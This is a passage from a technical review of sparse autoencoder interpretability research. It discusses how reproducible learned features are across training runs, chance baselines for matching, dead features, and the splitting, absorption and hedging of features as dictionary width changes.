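Automatically written explanations did not reveal that the network was random, since its features could still score highly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had already found this in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised the networks in three ways: by restoring the published weights from before training, by redrawing every weight matrix with its original mean and variance, and by redrawing everything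 except the token embeddings and the output matrix. For 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote explanations and then used them to judge whether the feature fired on highlighted tokens.

In many settings, explanations for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones, especially in larger models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with fresh Gaussian noise at every occurrence, and the scores fell to near chance. High scores apparently require each token to have a consistent vector, but not a trained network.

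In the random networks, a feature's strongest activations were usually on one or a few tokens, while in the trained networks they spread over more tokens in later layers. A feature that fires only on one word is easy to explain even if the network has learned nothing, because the word is in the text.

Even these simple features don't recur from run to run in the random GPT-2, possibly because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs have 16,384 features. Most tokens can't have a feature to themselves, and different runs may group them differently.

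### Firing sets of rare and common features

The Jaccard index expected by chance between two features' firing sets follows the same formula as for the active sets of two texts, *p*/(2 − *p*). Here *p* is the share of tokens on which each feature fires. If two unrelated features each fire on 30% of tokens, their expected index is 0.18. With a match threshold of 0.1, two unrelated features that each fire on more than about 18% of tokens would usually match by chance.

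Very rare features can also match by chance. Suppose every feature fires on three tokens in a sample of 5,000. Two features have about a 0.2% chance of sharing at least one of those tokens, and a single shared token gives a Jaccard index of 1/5. If one feature is compared with 4,096 candidates, about seven would reach that level by chance. A larger sample mostly solves this problem.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* shows how such baselines change a conclusion. In an Expander SAE, each decoder direction can use only a fixed number of the activation's coordinates, such as 7 out of 512. The paper compares these SAEs with ordinary dense ones on Pythia-70M and counts a feature as novel if its Jaccard index with every dense feature is below 0.1. The baseline replaces each feature's firing set with random sets of the same size.

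| Compared with dense SAEs | Novel features | Random firing sets |
|---|---|---|
| Expander, 7 coordinates | 85% | 97% |
| Expander, 50 coordinates | 68% | close to 100% |
| Expander, 200 coordinates | 60% | 100% |
| Dense SAE with another seed | 68% | not given |

Of the most restricted SAE's features, 85% are novel, but 68% of a dense SAE's features are also novel by this standard when compared with a dense SAE from another seed, so the restriction accounts for only about 17 points. Expander SAEs with 50 or 200 coordinates differ from a dense SAE no more than a dense SAE from another seed does. Novel features were also rarer, firing on a median of 0.8% to 1.0% of tokens, while features with a Jaccard index above 0.5 typically fired on 2.5% or more.

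The Expander SAE doesn't fit this pattern when it may use all 512 coordinates. It is then a dense SAE with tied encoder and decoder weights, yet only 5.8% of its features are novel, far below the 68% for two dense SAEs with different seeds. A possible explanation is that it shared its starting weights with one of the SAEs in the comparison.

### How a shared start creates agreement

If two SAEs start with the same decoder, each feature has a cosine of 1 with its counterpart before training begins. Training may not undo this, since Korznikov and colleagues observed that the loss levels off early, while decoder directions are still near their starting values. If two runs each move a direction until its cosine with the starting direction is 0.9, and the two movements are unrelated, the resulting directions still have a cosine of about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other, so they count as a match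 at a threshold of 0.7. If each run moves the direction further, until its cosine with the starting direction is 0.8, the cosine between the two results is about 0.64, still more than four times the random level in 768 dimensions.

Features that never fire may stay even closer to their starting values. The same problem can affect comparisons between layers if the layers' SAEs share a seed, as in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs.

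Agreement between runs can also be temporary. In Liu's experiments, giving dead features new weights made the MMCS jump to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of SAEs trained without this step. The SAEs would have seemed highly reproducible if they had been compared only at epoch 10. Such resets often point a dead feature at an input that the SAE reconstructs badly. If two runs reconstruct the same inputs badly, their reset features could therefore get nearly the same directions, which would explain the jump.

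### The case of archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed a design that was meant to make dictionaries more stable. They first run k-means on the activations and store the cluster centres as the rows of a matrix *C*. Each feature direction must then be a weighted average of these centres, with weights that are nonnegative and add up to one. The relaxed version adds a small correction of limited length:

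$$D=WC+\Lambda,\qquad W_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j W_{ij}=1,\quad \|\Lambda_i\|\le\delta$$

Training changes *W* and Λ but not *C*. The idea is that directions tied to real data have less freedom to differ between runs.

Fel and colleagues measured stability as the average cosine similarity over the best one-to-one match. On DINOv2 with 2,000 features, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.927, against 0.542 for a TopK SAE and 0.710 for a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. It explained almost as much variance as the TopK SAE (89.3% against 89.5%).

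Their published pseudocode, however, initialises *W* to the identity matrix and Λ to zero, so the initial decoder is the list of cluster centres. Brzozowski and Chung point out that if every run uses the same centres, every run starts with the same decoder. The encoder's random weights still differ between runs, but they affect the decoder only through training. The TopK SAEs in the comparison did not start from a shared decoder.

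Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability (agreement at the end of training) from stabilisation (runs that start apart coming together). To test for stabilisation, they trained pairs of SAEs of width 4,096 on Pythia-160M and tracked the MMCS throughout training. They report distances, which are one minus the cosines given here.

With the shared start, the archetypal pair stayed at an MMCS of about 1 throughout. When *W* and Λ started from different random values, the MMCS rose from about 0.12 to 0.65 over 50 million tokens. The chance level for this width and dimension is 0.13, so these two runs began with no more agreement than chance. An ordinary TopK pair with random starts reached 0.83. The archetypal runs converged, but more slowly than runs without the constraint.

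However, the random start may have put the archetypal SAE at a disadvantage, because random averages of many centres could be a poor starting point. A second experiment avoids this problem by initialising the decoder of an ordinary TopK SAE with the cluster centres. The table shows the average cosine similarity over one-to-one matches, with explained variance in brackets.

| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
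|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 (0.573) | 0.80 (0.937) |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 (0.542) | 0.83 (0.758) |
| TopK, shared start | 0.93 (0.570) | 0.89 (0.914) |

The shared start alone gave more agreement and better reconstruction than the full archetypal method. Switching off the archetypal constraint while keeping the shared start gave exactly the same scores as the last row. This isn't separate evidence, because the resulting SAE is mathematically the same as a TopK SAE that starts from the cluster centres.

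The experiments are small, using DINOv2 data from a single class of images, rabbits, and language data from one layer of one model, with no search over settings. But the objection to the original comparison doesn't depend on their size, since a score that begins at 1 can't be evidence that separate runs converge. Gerasimov and colleagues also could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text, which fits the poor reconstruction on Pythia.

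Brzozowski and Chung raise a second problem with the original scores. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised the activations, but the public code does not include this step. Standardising would remove the mean. Without it, the cluster centres all point partly in the same direction, and the cosines between them are too high. Neither problem affects the method's other claimed benefits, such as keeping directions close to real data, and Brzozowski and Chung do not settle whether the method has them.

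The ordinary TopK SAE's low score also depends on the setup. *Beyond SAEs* reports an average of 0.88 over one-to-one matches for TopK SAEs on a DINOv2 model, far above the 0.542 in Fel and colleagues' comparison. The SAEs in *Beyond SAEs* had four times as many features as dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Fel and colleagues' had 2,000 features, with about a tenth active at a time, so the two scores come from different kinds of dictionary.

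The phrase "different seeds" causes some of the confusion because it can refer to different starting weights or a different order of the training data. Paulo and Belrose varied the starting weights and kept the data order fixed, as did Song and colleagues. Fel and colleagues varied the data order and the encoder's starting weights, but not those of the archetypal decoder. Plotting agreement from the first training step, as Brzozowski and Chung propose, would show whether runs started with the same decoder weights, because runs with independently initialized decoders should start near the chance level.

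## Dead and rarely active features

A feature that never fires still has a direction in the dictionary, so any comparison of directions includes it. If it has kept its starting weights, it matches at chance level between independent runs and perfectly between runs that started from the same weights. For features that fire only a few times, any measure of when they fire uses very little data.

### Why features die

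A feature's encoder row learns from the reconstruction error only on tokens where the feature is active, because on all other tokens ReLU or TopK sets its coefficient to zero and no gradient reaches its weights. A feature that is inactive on every token therefore gets no gradient that could make it useful. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. Some features always have negative encoder outputs, which ReLU turns into zeros. Others, in TopK SAEs, have positive outputs that never rank among the *k* largest.

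Many features are in this state before training begins. If *μ* is the mean activation and the biases start at zero, the encoder output of feature *i* is

$$w_i\cdot h=w_i\cdot\mu+w_i\cdot(h-\mu)$$

The first term is the same on every token. If it equals −10 and the second term has a standard deviation of 1, practically no token will lift the output above zero. Simon and colleagues measure this problem by γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features that ReLU silenced at the start, and 0.89 with the share that TopK silenced. With identical SAE settings, 72% of features were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, and almost none were dead on GPT-2.

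Sparsity also affects how many features are dead, because a smaller *k* allows fewer features to be active on each input. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trains SAEs of width 9,216 on text embeddings for medical search. The share of dead features was 29% with *k* = 64, 14% with *k* = 128 and 4% with *k* = 256.

### How training revives them

Besides resetting a dead feature's weights, as the previous section described, training can include the auxiliary loss that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. After the ordinary reconstruction, the training code computes the remaining error *h* − *ĥ*. It then selects the dead features with the largest encoder outputs, reconstructs the error from them alone, and adds the squared difference to the loss. This gives dead features a gradient towards whatever the live ones have missed. Gao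 and colleagues also started each encoder as the transpose of its decoder. With both measures, only 7% of features were dead in an SAE with 16 million features, whereas up to 90% died without any precautions.

Two SAEs of the same width can differ greatly in their number of live features just because one was trained with the auxiliary loss. In *Explanations that Transfer*, the loss cut the number of dead features from 2,713 to 38 at *k* = 64. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports almost no dead features with the loss, but found that 54% to 69% of features were dead in standard SAEs trained without it on three layers of Gemma 2 2B.

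The auxiliary loss doesn't help every dead feature. It applies ReLU before reconstructing the error, so features with negative outputs still get no gradient, as Simon and colleagues point out. In the many SAEs that subtract a learned bias from the activation before encoding it, these features can recover only as the bias approaches the mean activation. On one layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75% of features were dead after ordinary training and 25% with the auxiliary loss. Starting the bias at the centre of the activations kept the share of dead features near zero throughout training.

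The loss also does not cover features that fire too rarely to be useful but too often to count as dead. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adds a similar loss for these features.

### How long a silence counts as death

Studies choose very different observation windows:

| Study | A feature is dead if it is silent on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
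| Gao and colleagues | 10 million tokens | Counting dead features |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | More than 20 batches in a row, or about 164,000 tokens | Choosing features for the auxiliary loss |
| *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* | 5,000 held-out tokens | Counting dead features |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | The whole training corpus and all training queries | Counting dead features |

If a feature fires on a share *p* of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the probability that it stays silent for *n* tokens in a row is about e^(−*pn*). A feature that fires once per million tokens has an 85% chance of staying silent for 164,000 tokens and a 0.005% chance of staying silent for 10 million. It would usually count as dead under the second definition in the table, but almost never under the first.

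*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in the version whose directions use 200 coordinates, an average of 0.7% of features, or about 29 of 4,096, were dead on the 5,000 held-out tokens. In a separate analysis of one run on 128,000 tokens, all 4,096 features fired. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial activations, the supposedly dead features of some SAEs also fired occasionally, at intervals much longer than the window used to label them dead.

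Simon and colleagues' formula for the share of features that ReLU silences at the start of training includes the sample size *N* explicitly:

$$P(\text{dead})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),\qquad C=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For γ = 5, the formula gives the same SAE 27% dead features on 1,000 tokens, 20% on 100,000 and 15% on 10 million.

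Whether a feature looks dead depends on the content of the corpus as well as its size. A feature for Arabic script will look dead on any amount of purely English text. Firings also tend to cluster in particular documents, so a feature can go longer without firing than it would if firings were independent. Counts of dead features are therefore comparable between SAEs only if both ran on the same text.

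### The denominator

Suppose two dictionaries each have 10,000 features, 2,000 of them dead, and 6,000 live features in one match 6,000 in the other. The match rate is 60% if dead features are counted and 75% if they are excluded.

Now suppose both runs started from the same weights, the same 2,000 features died in both, and the directions of those features never moved. Each dead feature has a cosine of 1 with its counterpart. The match rate over all features rises to 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%, although the live features agree no better than before.

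A mean changes in the same way. Suppose the matched live pairs have a cosine of 0.9 and the other 2,000 live pairs have a cosine of 0.3. If the dictionaries are initialized independently in 768 dimensions, a dead feature's best cosine is about 0.14.

| Features counted | Match rate | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| All, independent starts | 60% | 0.63 |
| Live only | 75% | 0.75 |
| All, shared start and unmoved dead features | 80% | 0.80 |

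Dead features can thus push a score down or up, depending on how the runs began. Leaving them out of both dictionaries before matching removes this effect, but the match rate can then differ between the two dictionaries. If the second dictionary had only 500 dead features, the same 6,000 matches would be 75% of the first dictionary's live features and 63% of the second's. The rate can also be high simply because a dictionary has few live features. An SAE with only 1,000 live features, 900 of them matched, would score 90%, higher than the dictionaries in the example, although it has far fewer reproducible features. The number of live features therefore needs to appear next to the rate.

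Dead features never enter an input's active set, so they can't affect the overlap between two inputs' sets. But they make the chance level too low if it is computed from the dictionary's full width. For random sets of 32 features, the formula *k*/(2*F* − *k*) gives 0.0016 with all 10,000 features and 0.0020 with the 8,000 live ones. If 72% of the dictionary were dead, as on AlphaFold3, the correct level would be 0.0057, more than three times the width-based figure. The version of the formula that uses each feature's firing rate needs no correction, because a dead feature's rate is zero. Dead features also hardly change the chance level for decoder cosines.

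### Few firings, noisy scores

Rare features are alive, but their firing sets are small samples. Suppose two features have a true Jaccard index of 0.5, so that half of the tokens that activate either feature activate both. If the corpus contains only four such tokens, the number that activate both behaves like the number of heads in four coin tosses:

| Shared tokens | Measured Jaccard index | Probability |
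|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 6% |

With a match threshold of 0.7, this pair would pass 31% of the time. With 400 such tokens instead of four, the measured index would fall between 0.45 and 0.55 about 95% of the time, and the pair would almost never pass.

Correlations between rarely active features are just as fragile. If two features each fire on only one token in the corpus, their correlation is exactly 1 when it's the same token and about 0 when it isn't, however strongly they fire. If one feature fires equally strongly on two tokens and the other fires on only one of them, the correlation is about 0.71, which would also pass a threshold of 0.7.

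Such small counts can occur even in large samples. *Towards Universality* (2024) correlates features of Pythia with features of Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, over 1 million tokens. A feature that fires on two tokens per million would be expected to fire only twice. Searching for the best partner makes the problem worse, because it favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance.

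Decoder cosines don't have this kind of sampling error, because they are computed directly from the weights. But training provides fewer examples for learning a rare feature. Over 500 million training tokens, a feature that fires once per million tokens is active only 500 times, while one that fires on 1% of tokens is active 5 million times. This difference may partly explain low cosines for rare features.

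### Do frequent features recur more often?

Song and colleagues sorted the matched features of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by how often they fired:

| Firings per million tokens | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Features in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 0.514 | 0.28 | 127 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 0.742 | 0.30 | 2,542 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 0.837 | 0.21 | 10,013 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 0.888 | 0.16 | 3,548 |
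| 26,700 to 592,200 | 0.964 | 0.09 | 33 |

The mean rises with each frequency band. The large standard deviations in the first two rows show that rare features vary a lot, and some have very close counterparts. The table covers 16,263 of the 16,384 features. The other 121 presumably never fired or fired too rarely to fall into any band.

Rare features can also affect comparisons between SAE designs. In Song and colleagues' experiments, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had more features in the lowest frequency bands than TopK SAEs, and these features lowered the ReLU SAEs' average.

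An experiment on artificial data suggests one reason for the trend. Song and colleagues built 800 true features in ten groups of 80, with the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest, and trained SAEs with only 80 features. Each group's share of the SAE features was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.34. By that rule, the most common group gets about 36 of the 80 features and the rarest fewer than two, compared with about 27 and three under a proportional division. Because the rare groups get so few features, different runs can easily learn different directions for them.

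*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* finds the same tendency when the SAEs differ in more than their seeds. More prevalent features were more likely to have matches in wider SAEs and in SAEs trained on other texts.

The difference in frequency can be modest, however. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, unstable features (those that almost never reappeared in other runs) fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, and stable ones on 0.44%. Both figures are far above the rates in Song and colleagues' two rarest bands, so features that fire more often than those can also be unstable.

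Paulo and Belrose found clearer exceptions when they counted firings over 10 million tokens and compared one SAE with eight others. The most frequent features tended to have a match in all eight, and the rarest in none. But many orphans fired more often than features that all eight SAEs shared, and over much of the range, frequency seemed to fall as similarity rose. Frequency alone therefore does not reliably predict whether a particular feature will recur. Song and colleagues also used TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, but the two studies' SAEs differed in width, training length and place in the network.

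### Which features should count most?

Most ways of summarising a comparison are weighted averages:

$$\bar s=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *sᵢ* is feature *i*'s cosine with its partner, or 1 for a match and 0 for an orphan. Setting every weight to 1 counts all features equally. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* does this when it divides matches by the full width of the dictionary. A weight of 0 for dead features gives the live-only score. Both describe the dictionary as a list.

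Weighting by firing frequency changes the measure to the probability that a randomly chosen feature activation comes from a feature with a counterpart. Weighting by reconstructed variance also takes the strength of the activations into account. If decoder columns have length one, a simple weight is the firing rate times the average squared coefficient when the feature fires. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens with a coefficient of 2 gets 0.04, while one that fires on 0.1% with a coefficient of 10 gets 0.10. Frequency weighting would give the first feature ten times the weight of the second. The variance weights are approximate because features with overlapping directions can reconstruct the same part of an activation vector.

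An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that variance weighting would favour reproducible features by more than their frequency alone would. They separately removed a group of stable features and a group of unstable features four times as large from the reconstruction. Based on average frequencies, the unstable group had about 1.6 times as many firings. Removing the unstable group nevertheless reduced explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable group reduced it much more.

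The objection to weighting by frequency is that rare features barely affect the score. Song and colleagues' table gives an unweighted mean cosine of 0.83. The frequency-weighted mean is roughly 0.89, taking the geometric midpoint of each band as its frequency. If all 2,669 features in the two rarest bands had a cosine of zero, the unweighted mean would drop by 0.12, but the weighted mean would drop by less than 0.001. The 33 most frequent features account for about 15% of the total weight.

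Some rare features are the ones a researcher wants to find. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised half of the diaphragm that fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples. Its explanation was among the most accurate in the study, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.97. The study found no correlation between how often features fired and how interpretable they were. Song and colleagues warn that even unweighted consistency scores may lead researchers to overlook features for minority groups, languages with little training data or infrequent behaviours, because these features recur less reliably.

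Reporting the score separately for each frequency band, as Song and colleagues do, avoids choosing one set of weights. The bands at the two ends may contain few features, so their averages are less certain than those in the middle. In Song and colleagues' case, the rarest band has 127 features and the most frequent has 33.

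## Dictionary size, feature splitting and absorption

A wider dictionary has room for rarer features, but widening also changes the existing ones. Several specific features may replace a broad one (splitting), or the broad feature may stop firing on some inputs that fit its concept (absorption). In a dictionary that is too narrow, one feature may blend concepts that tend to occur together (hedging). These changes affect directions and firing sets differently, so two dictionaries of different widths can seem to share most of their features under one measure and hardly any under another.

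### Why a broad feature splits

Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a wider SAE, three features replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and with a small "l" in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They say such a split need not be a problem because both features are easy to identify. But splitting can go unnoticed. Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several.

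An example with four cases shows why training favours splitting. Let *p* be a direction of length one that stands for a parent concept. Let *q₁* to *q₄* be four more directions of length one that are perpendicular to *p* and add up to zero. Whenever the parent concept is present, the activation is *p* plus one of the four, each equally often. Three dictionaries could represent these activations:

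| Features in the dictionary | Active per token | Sum of coefficients | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four children, each (*p* + *qᵢ*)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| *p* and the four *qᵢ* | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Replacing the parent with four children removes the error without making more features active. The last dictionary also removes the error and keeps a feature for the parent, but it needs a fifth feature, two active features on every token instead of one, and a larger sum of coefficients. Both a TopK limit and an L1 penalty therefore favour the four children.

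The same pressure can combine concepts that the network might store separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al.) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but a wide SAE may instead learn nine features such as "blue square", because then only one has to be active.

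### One split under every measure

Now compare the parent in the narrow dictionary with its four children in the wide one. Each child has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the parent. It fires on a quarter of the parent's tokens and nowhere else, so their firing sets have a Jaccard index of 0.25. If the parent fires on a share *f* of all tokens, its coefficients and a child's have a correlation of

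$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{4-f}}$$

which is about 0.5 for a rare parent. With a threshold of 0.7, the measures disagree completely:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour by direction, wide to narrow | All four children match |
| One-to-one by direction | One child matches and three are orphans |
| Exclusive matching by direction | No match, because the parent has four candidates |
| Any rule, by activation correlation | No match |
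| Any rule, by firing-set Jaccard index | No match |

The direction matches barely pass the threshold. If the perpendicular parts were 10% longer than *p*, the cosine would be 0.67 and none of the matches would pass.

When a parent feature splits into *n* children that each take an equal share of its firings, the Jaccard index between the parent and each child is 1/*n* and the correlation is about 1/√*n*, regardless of the features' directions. The cosine depends only on the length of the children's components perpendicular to the parent, not on the number of children. Unequal splits are harder to notice. A child that takes 85% of the parent's firings has a Jaccard index of 0.85 and a correlation of about 0.92 with the parent, so it would appear to be the same feature.

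These differences add up over a whole dictionary. Suppose a narrow dictionary has 1,000 features and a wide one has 4,000. Of the narrow dictionary's features, 600 recur unchanged in the wide one and 400 each split into four, as above. The remaining 1,800 features in the wide dictionary resemble nothing in the narrow one.

| Rule, with a threshold of 0.7 | Share of narrow dictionary | Share of wide dictionary |
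|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour by direction | 100% | 55% |
| One-to-one by direction | 100% | 25% |
| Exclusive matching by direction | 60% | 15% |
| One-to-one by activation correlation | 60% | 15% |

All these figures describe the same two dictionaries. The one-to-one and exclusive counts differ by 400, which is the number of features that split. In real dictionaries, competing matches can have other causes, but a large difference is a reason to look for splits.

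Splitting also lowers the overlap between two inputs. Two texts that activate the same ten parent features have a Jaccard index of 1. If each parent splits into four and each text activates one random child of each parent, the texts share 2.5 features on average, and the index falls to about 0.14. This may partly explain why Karne's overlap scores were lower with SAEs 16 times as wide.

A child's firing set lies inside its parent's, but *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that searching for splits by this containment alone gives false pairs. One feature fired mainly on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", but also fired weakly wherever a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" did. Another fired on 20% of tokens, and its firing set contained those of many unrelated features. *Tree SAE* therefore also requires the directions of both features to point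 towards the child's concept. It estimates the concept's direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. In the four-child example, the parent has a cosine of 0.71 with each child's concept, whereas an unrelated frequent feature would have a cosine near zero.

### Absorption leaves holes in a feature

In absorption, a specific feature fires in place of a general one, and its direction includes a component for the general concept. *A is for Absorption* describes a feature in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that fired on most words starting with "S" but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead.

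The specific feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the first letter S, about a fifth of the general feature's cosine. But its coefficient was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the specific feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other feature did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the feature, which shows that the effect came from that component.

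The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE learns this arrangement. The same study trained SAEs with four features on artificial activations made from four perpendicular directions. When the true features occurred independently, the SAE found all four. When one of them (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), absorption appeared. In this second case, the parent was present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. The SAE can reconstruct the activations perfectly with or without absorption, but for these two features, absorption lowers the average number active per input from 0.30 to 0.25 and the average sum of coefficients from 0.30 to 0.27 (0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41).

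A comparison between an SAE with absorption and one without it would then give these scores:

| Feature | Decoder cosine | Firing-set Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Child | 0.71 | 1.00 |

If several children together absorbed 80% of the parent's firings, its Jaccard index would fall to 0.20, while its decoder cosine could stay at 1. In the "short" case, even the child's direction would hardly change, because removing a component with a cosine of 0.12 leaves a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the original. Both features would therefore count as shared by decoder similarity, and the absorption would go undetected. Encoder similarity is more likely to reveal it, because the parent's encoder needs a negative component to stop the parent from firing when the child does.

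The study found absorption in every SAE it tested, including SAEs for two other small language models. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs (65,000 features rather than 16,000) and in those with a lower L0. The reported rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where all the letter's own features are inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. The test also works only up to layer 17, because in later layers the model has already copied the letter to another token.

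### Hedging blends concepts in a narrow dictionary

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe the opposite problem. If an SAE has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately, it can reduce its error by mixing some of the second concept into the feature for the first.

Suppose 30% of activations equal *a*, 10% equal *a* + *b*, and the rest are zero, where *a* and *b* are perpendicular and have length one. The SAE has a single feature and no biases. If the feature's direction is *a*, it reconstructs the first group perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.10 across all activations. If its direction is 0.96*a* + 0.29*b*, the errors are 0.08 and 0.44, and the average is 0.07. Training favours the blended direction because squared error penalises one large mistake more than several small ones. An L1 penalty doesn't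 prevent this blending here, because *b* never occurs without *a* and the blended feature fires no more often than the pure one.

If two concepts tend to exclude each other, the SAE mixes a negative amount of the second into its feature for the first. If they occur independently, a single feature learned one of them correctly in the study's experiments.

Hedged directions also depend on the training text. If *a* occurred alone on 10% of inputs and with *b* on 30%, the best direction would be 0.76*a* + 0.65*b*. SAEs trained on these two kinds of text would have features with a cosine similarity of 0.92, even though the concepts are identical.

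*Feature Hedging* measures hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, continuing training, and recording how far the old decoder directions move along the new ones. It subtracts the movement along random directions, and it trains an unextended copy on the same text to isolate the effect of the new features. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far stronger at widths of 4,096 and below but still present at 65,536, the largest width tried. Changing L0 had much less effect than changing the width.

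| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common in | Wider dictionaries | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |
| What training gains | Lower error, fewer active features | Fewer active features | Lower error |
| Parent's direction | Several children near it | Nearly unchanged | Tilted towards related concepts |
| Parent's firing set | Divided among the children | Has gaps | Often unchanged |

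### Later remedies

Later training methods have reduced absorption, though sometimes with drawbacks. Matryoshka SAEs (see the section on overlap between inputs) must reconstruct the activation several times, using increasingly large parts of the dictionary. The smallest part has to reconstruct it without the specific features, so it can't leave gaps for them to fill. But that part is in effect a very narrow SAE, and *Feature Hedging* found that it hedges more. Changing the weights of the different reconstructions improved the balance between absorption and hedging but didn't eliminate either.

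Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE. Each child feature has an assigned parent and can fire only when the parent does, and the assignments can change during training. Their Tree SAEs matched or outperformed earlier designs on splitting and absorption. Jin, Wang and colleagues' *C²R* adds a training penalty when features with similar directions fire together. They report less splitting and absorption on three language models, without a loss in reconstruction quality. Comparing widths can therefore give different results with these designs than with the standard SAEs behind most published evidence.

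### New features and compound features

Leask and colleagues made the most direct comparison of dictionary sizes by moving features between SAEs. They used eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two on Gemma 2 2B. If adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. A worse reconstruction meant that the smaller SAE already had a similar feature, so the information they shared was counted twice.

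One study sorted the features of a larger SAE by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any feature in a smaller SAE, because testing every combination would take too long. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 features of the next smaller one. One of these fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had cosines of only about 0.3. On tokens where it fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore missing this feature rather than just describing it more coarsely. The cutoff for a close counterpart is partly a judgement, though, since the study used a cosine of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.

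Some features with a counterpart in the smaller SAE were close to several of its features, not just one, as "blue square" would be to "blue" and "square". To test whether large dictionaries contain many such compounds, the researchers trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a 49,152-wide SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to describe each direction. It broke down the direction for Albert Einstein, for example, into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others.

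A language model that saw only explanations of the parts picked the right original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled features of ordinary SAEs of similar width. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition misses much of what distinguishes the large SAE's features.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete and that many features of a large one were compounds. This doesn't rule out a canonical set that none of these SAEs learned, and they say they are uncertain whether one exists.

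### Too many features or too few

In artificial data, where the true features are known, Song and colleagues could measure both how well an SAE recovered them and how well separate training runs agreed. They used TopK SAEs with eight active features in two settings:

| | True features | SAE width | Mean cosine with true features | Mean cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too wide | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
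| Too narrow | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Both columns use the best one-to-one match. In the wide setting, only 80 of the SAE's 160 features can be matched to a true feature, so the 0.95 covers only those 80, while the comparison between runs covers all 160. If the best 80 pairs between runs had an average cosine of 0.95, the other 80 would average about 0.59. A dictionary can contain nearly all the true features and still look only moderately reproducible, because it also contains extra features that vary between runs.

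The narrow SAE has no spare features, but most of its directions are imperfect and also differ between runs. The two settings have different numbers of true features, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of width.

Song and colleagues found that common true features get more than their share of the dictionary. A real SAE could therefore have too many features for common concepts and too few for rare ones at the same time, and no single width would suit both.

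### The case for atomic features

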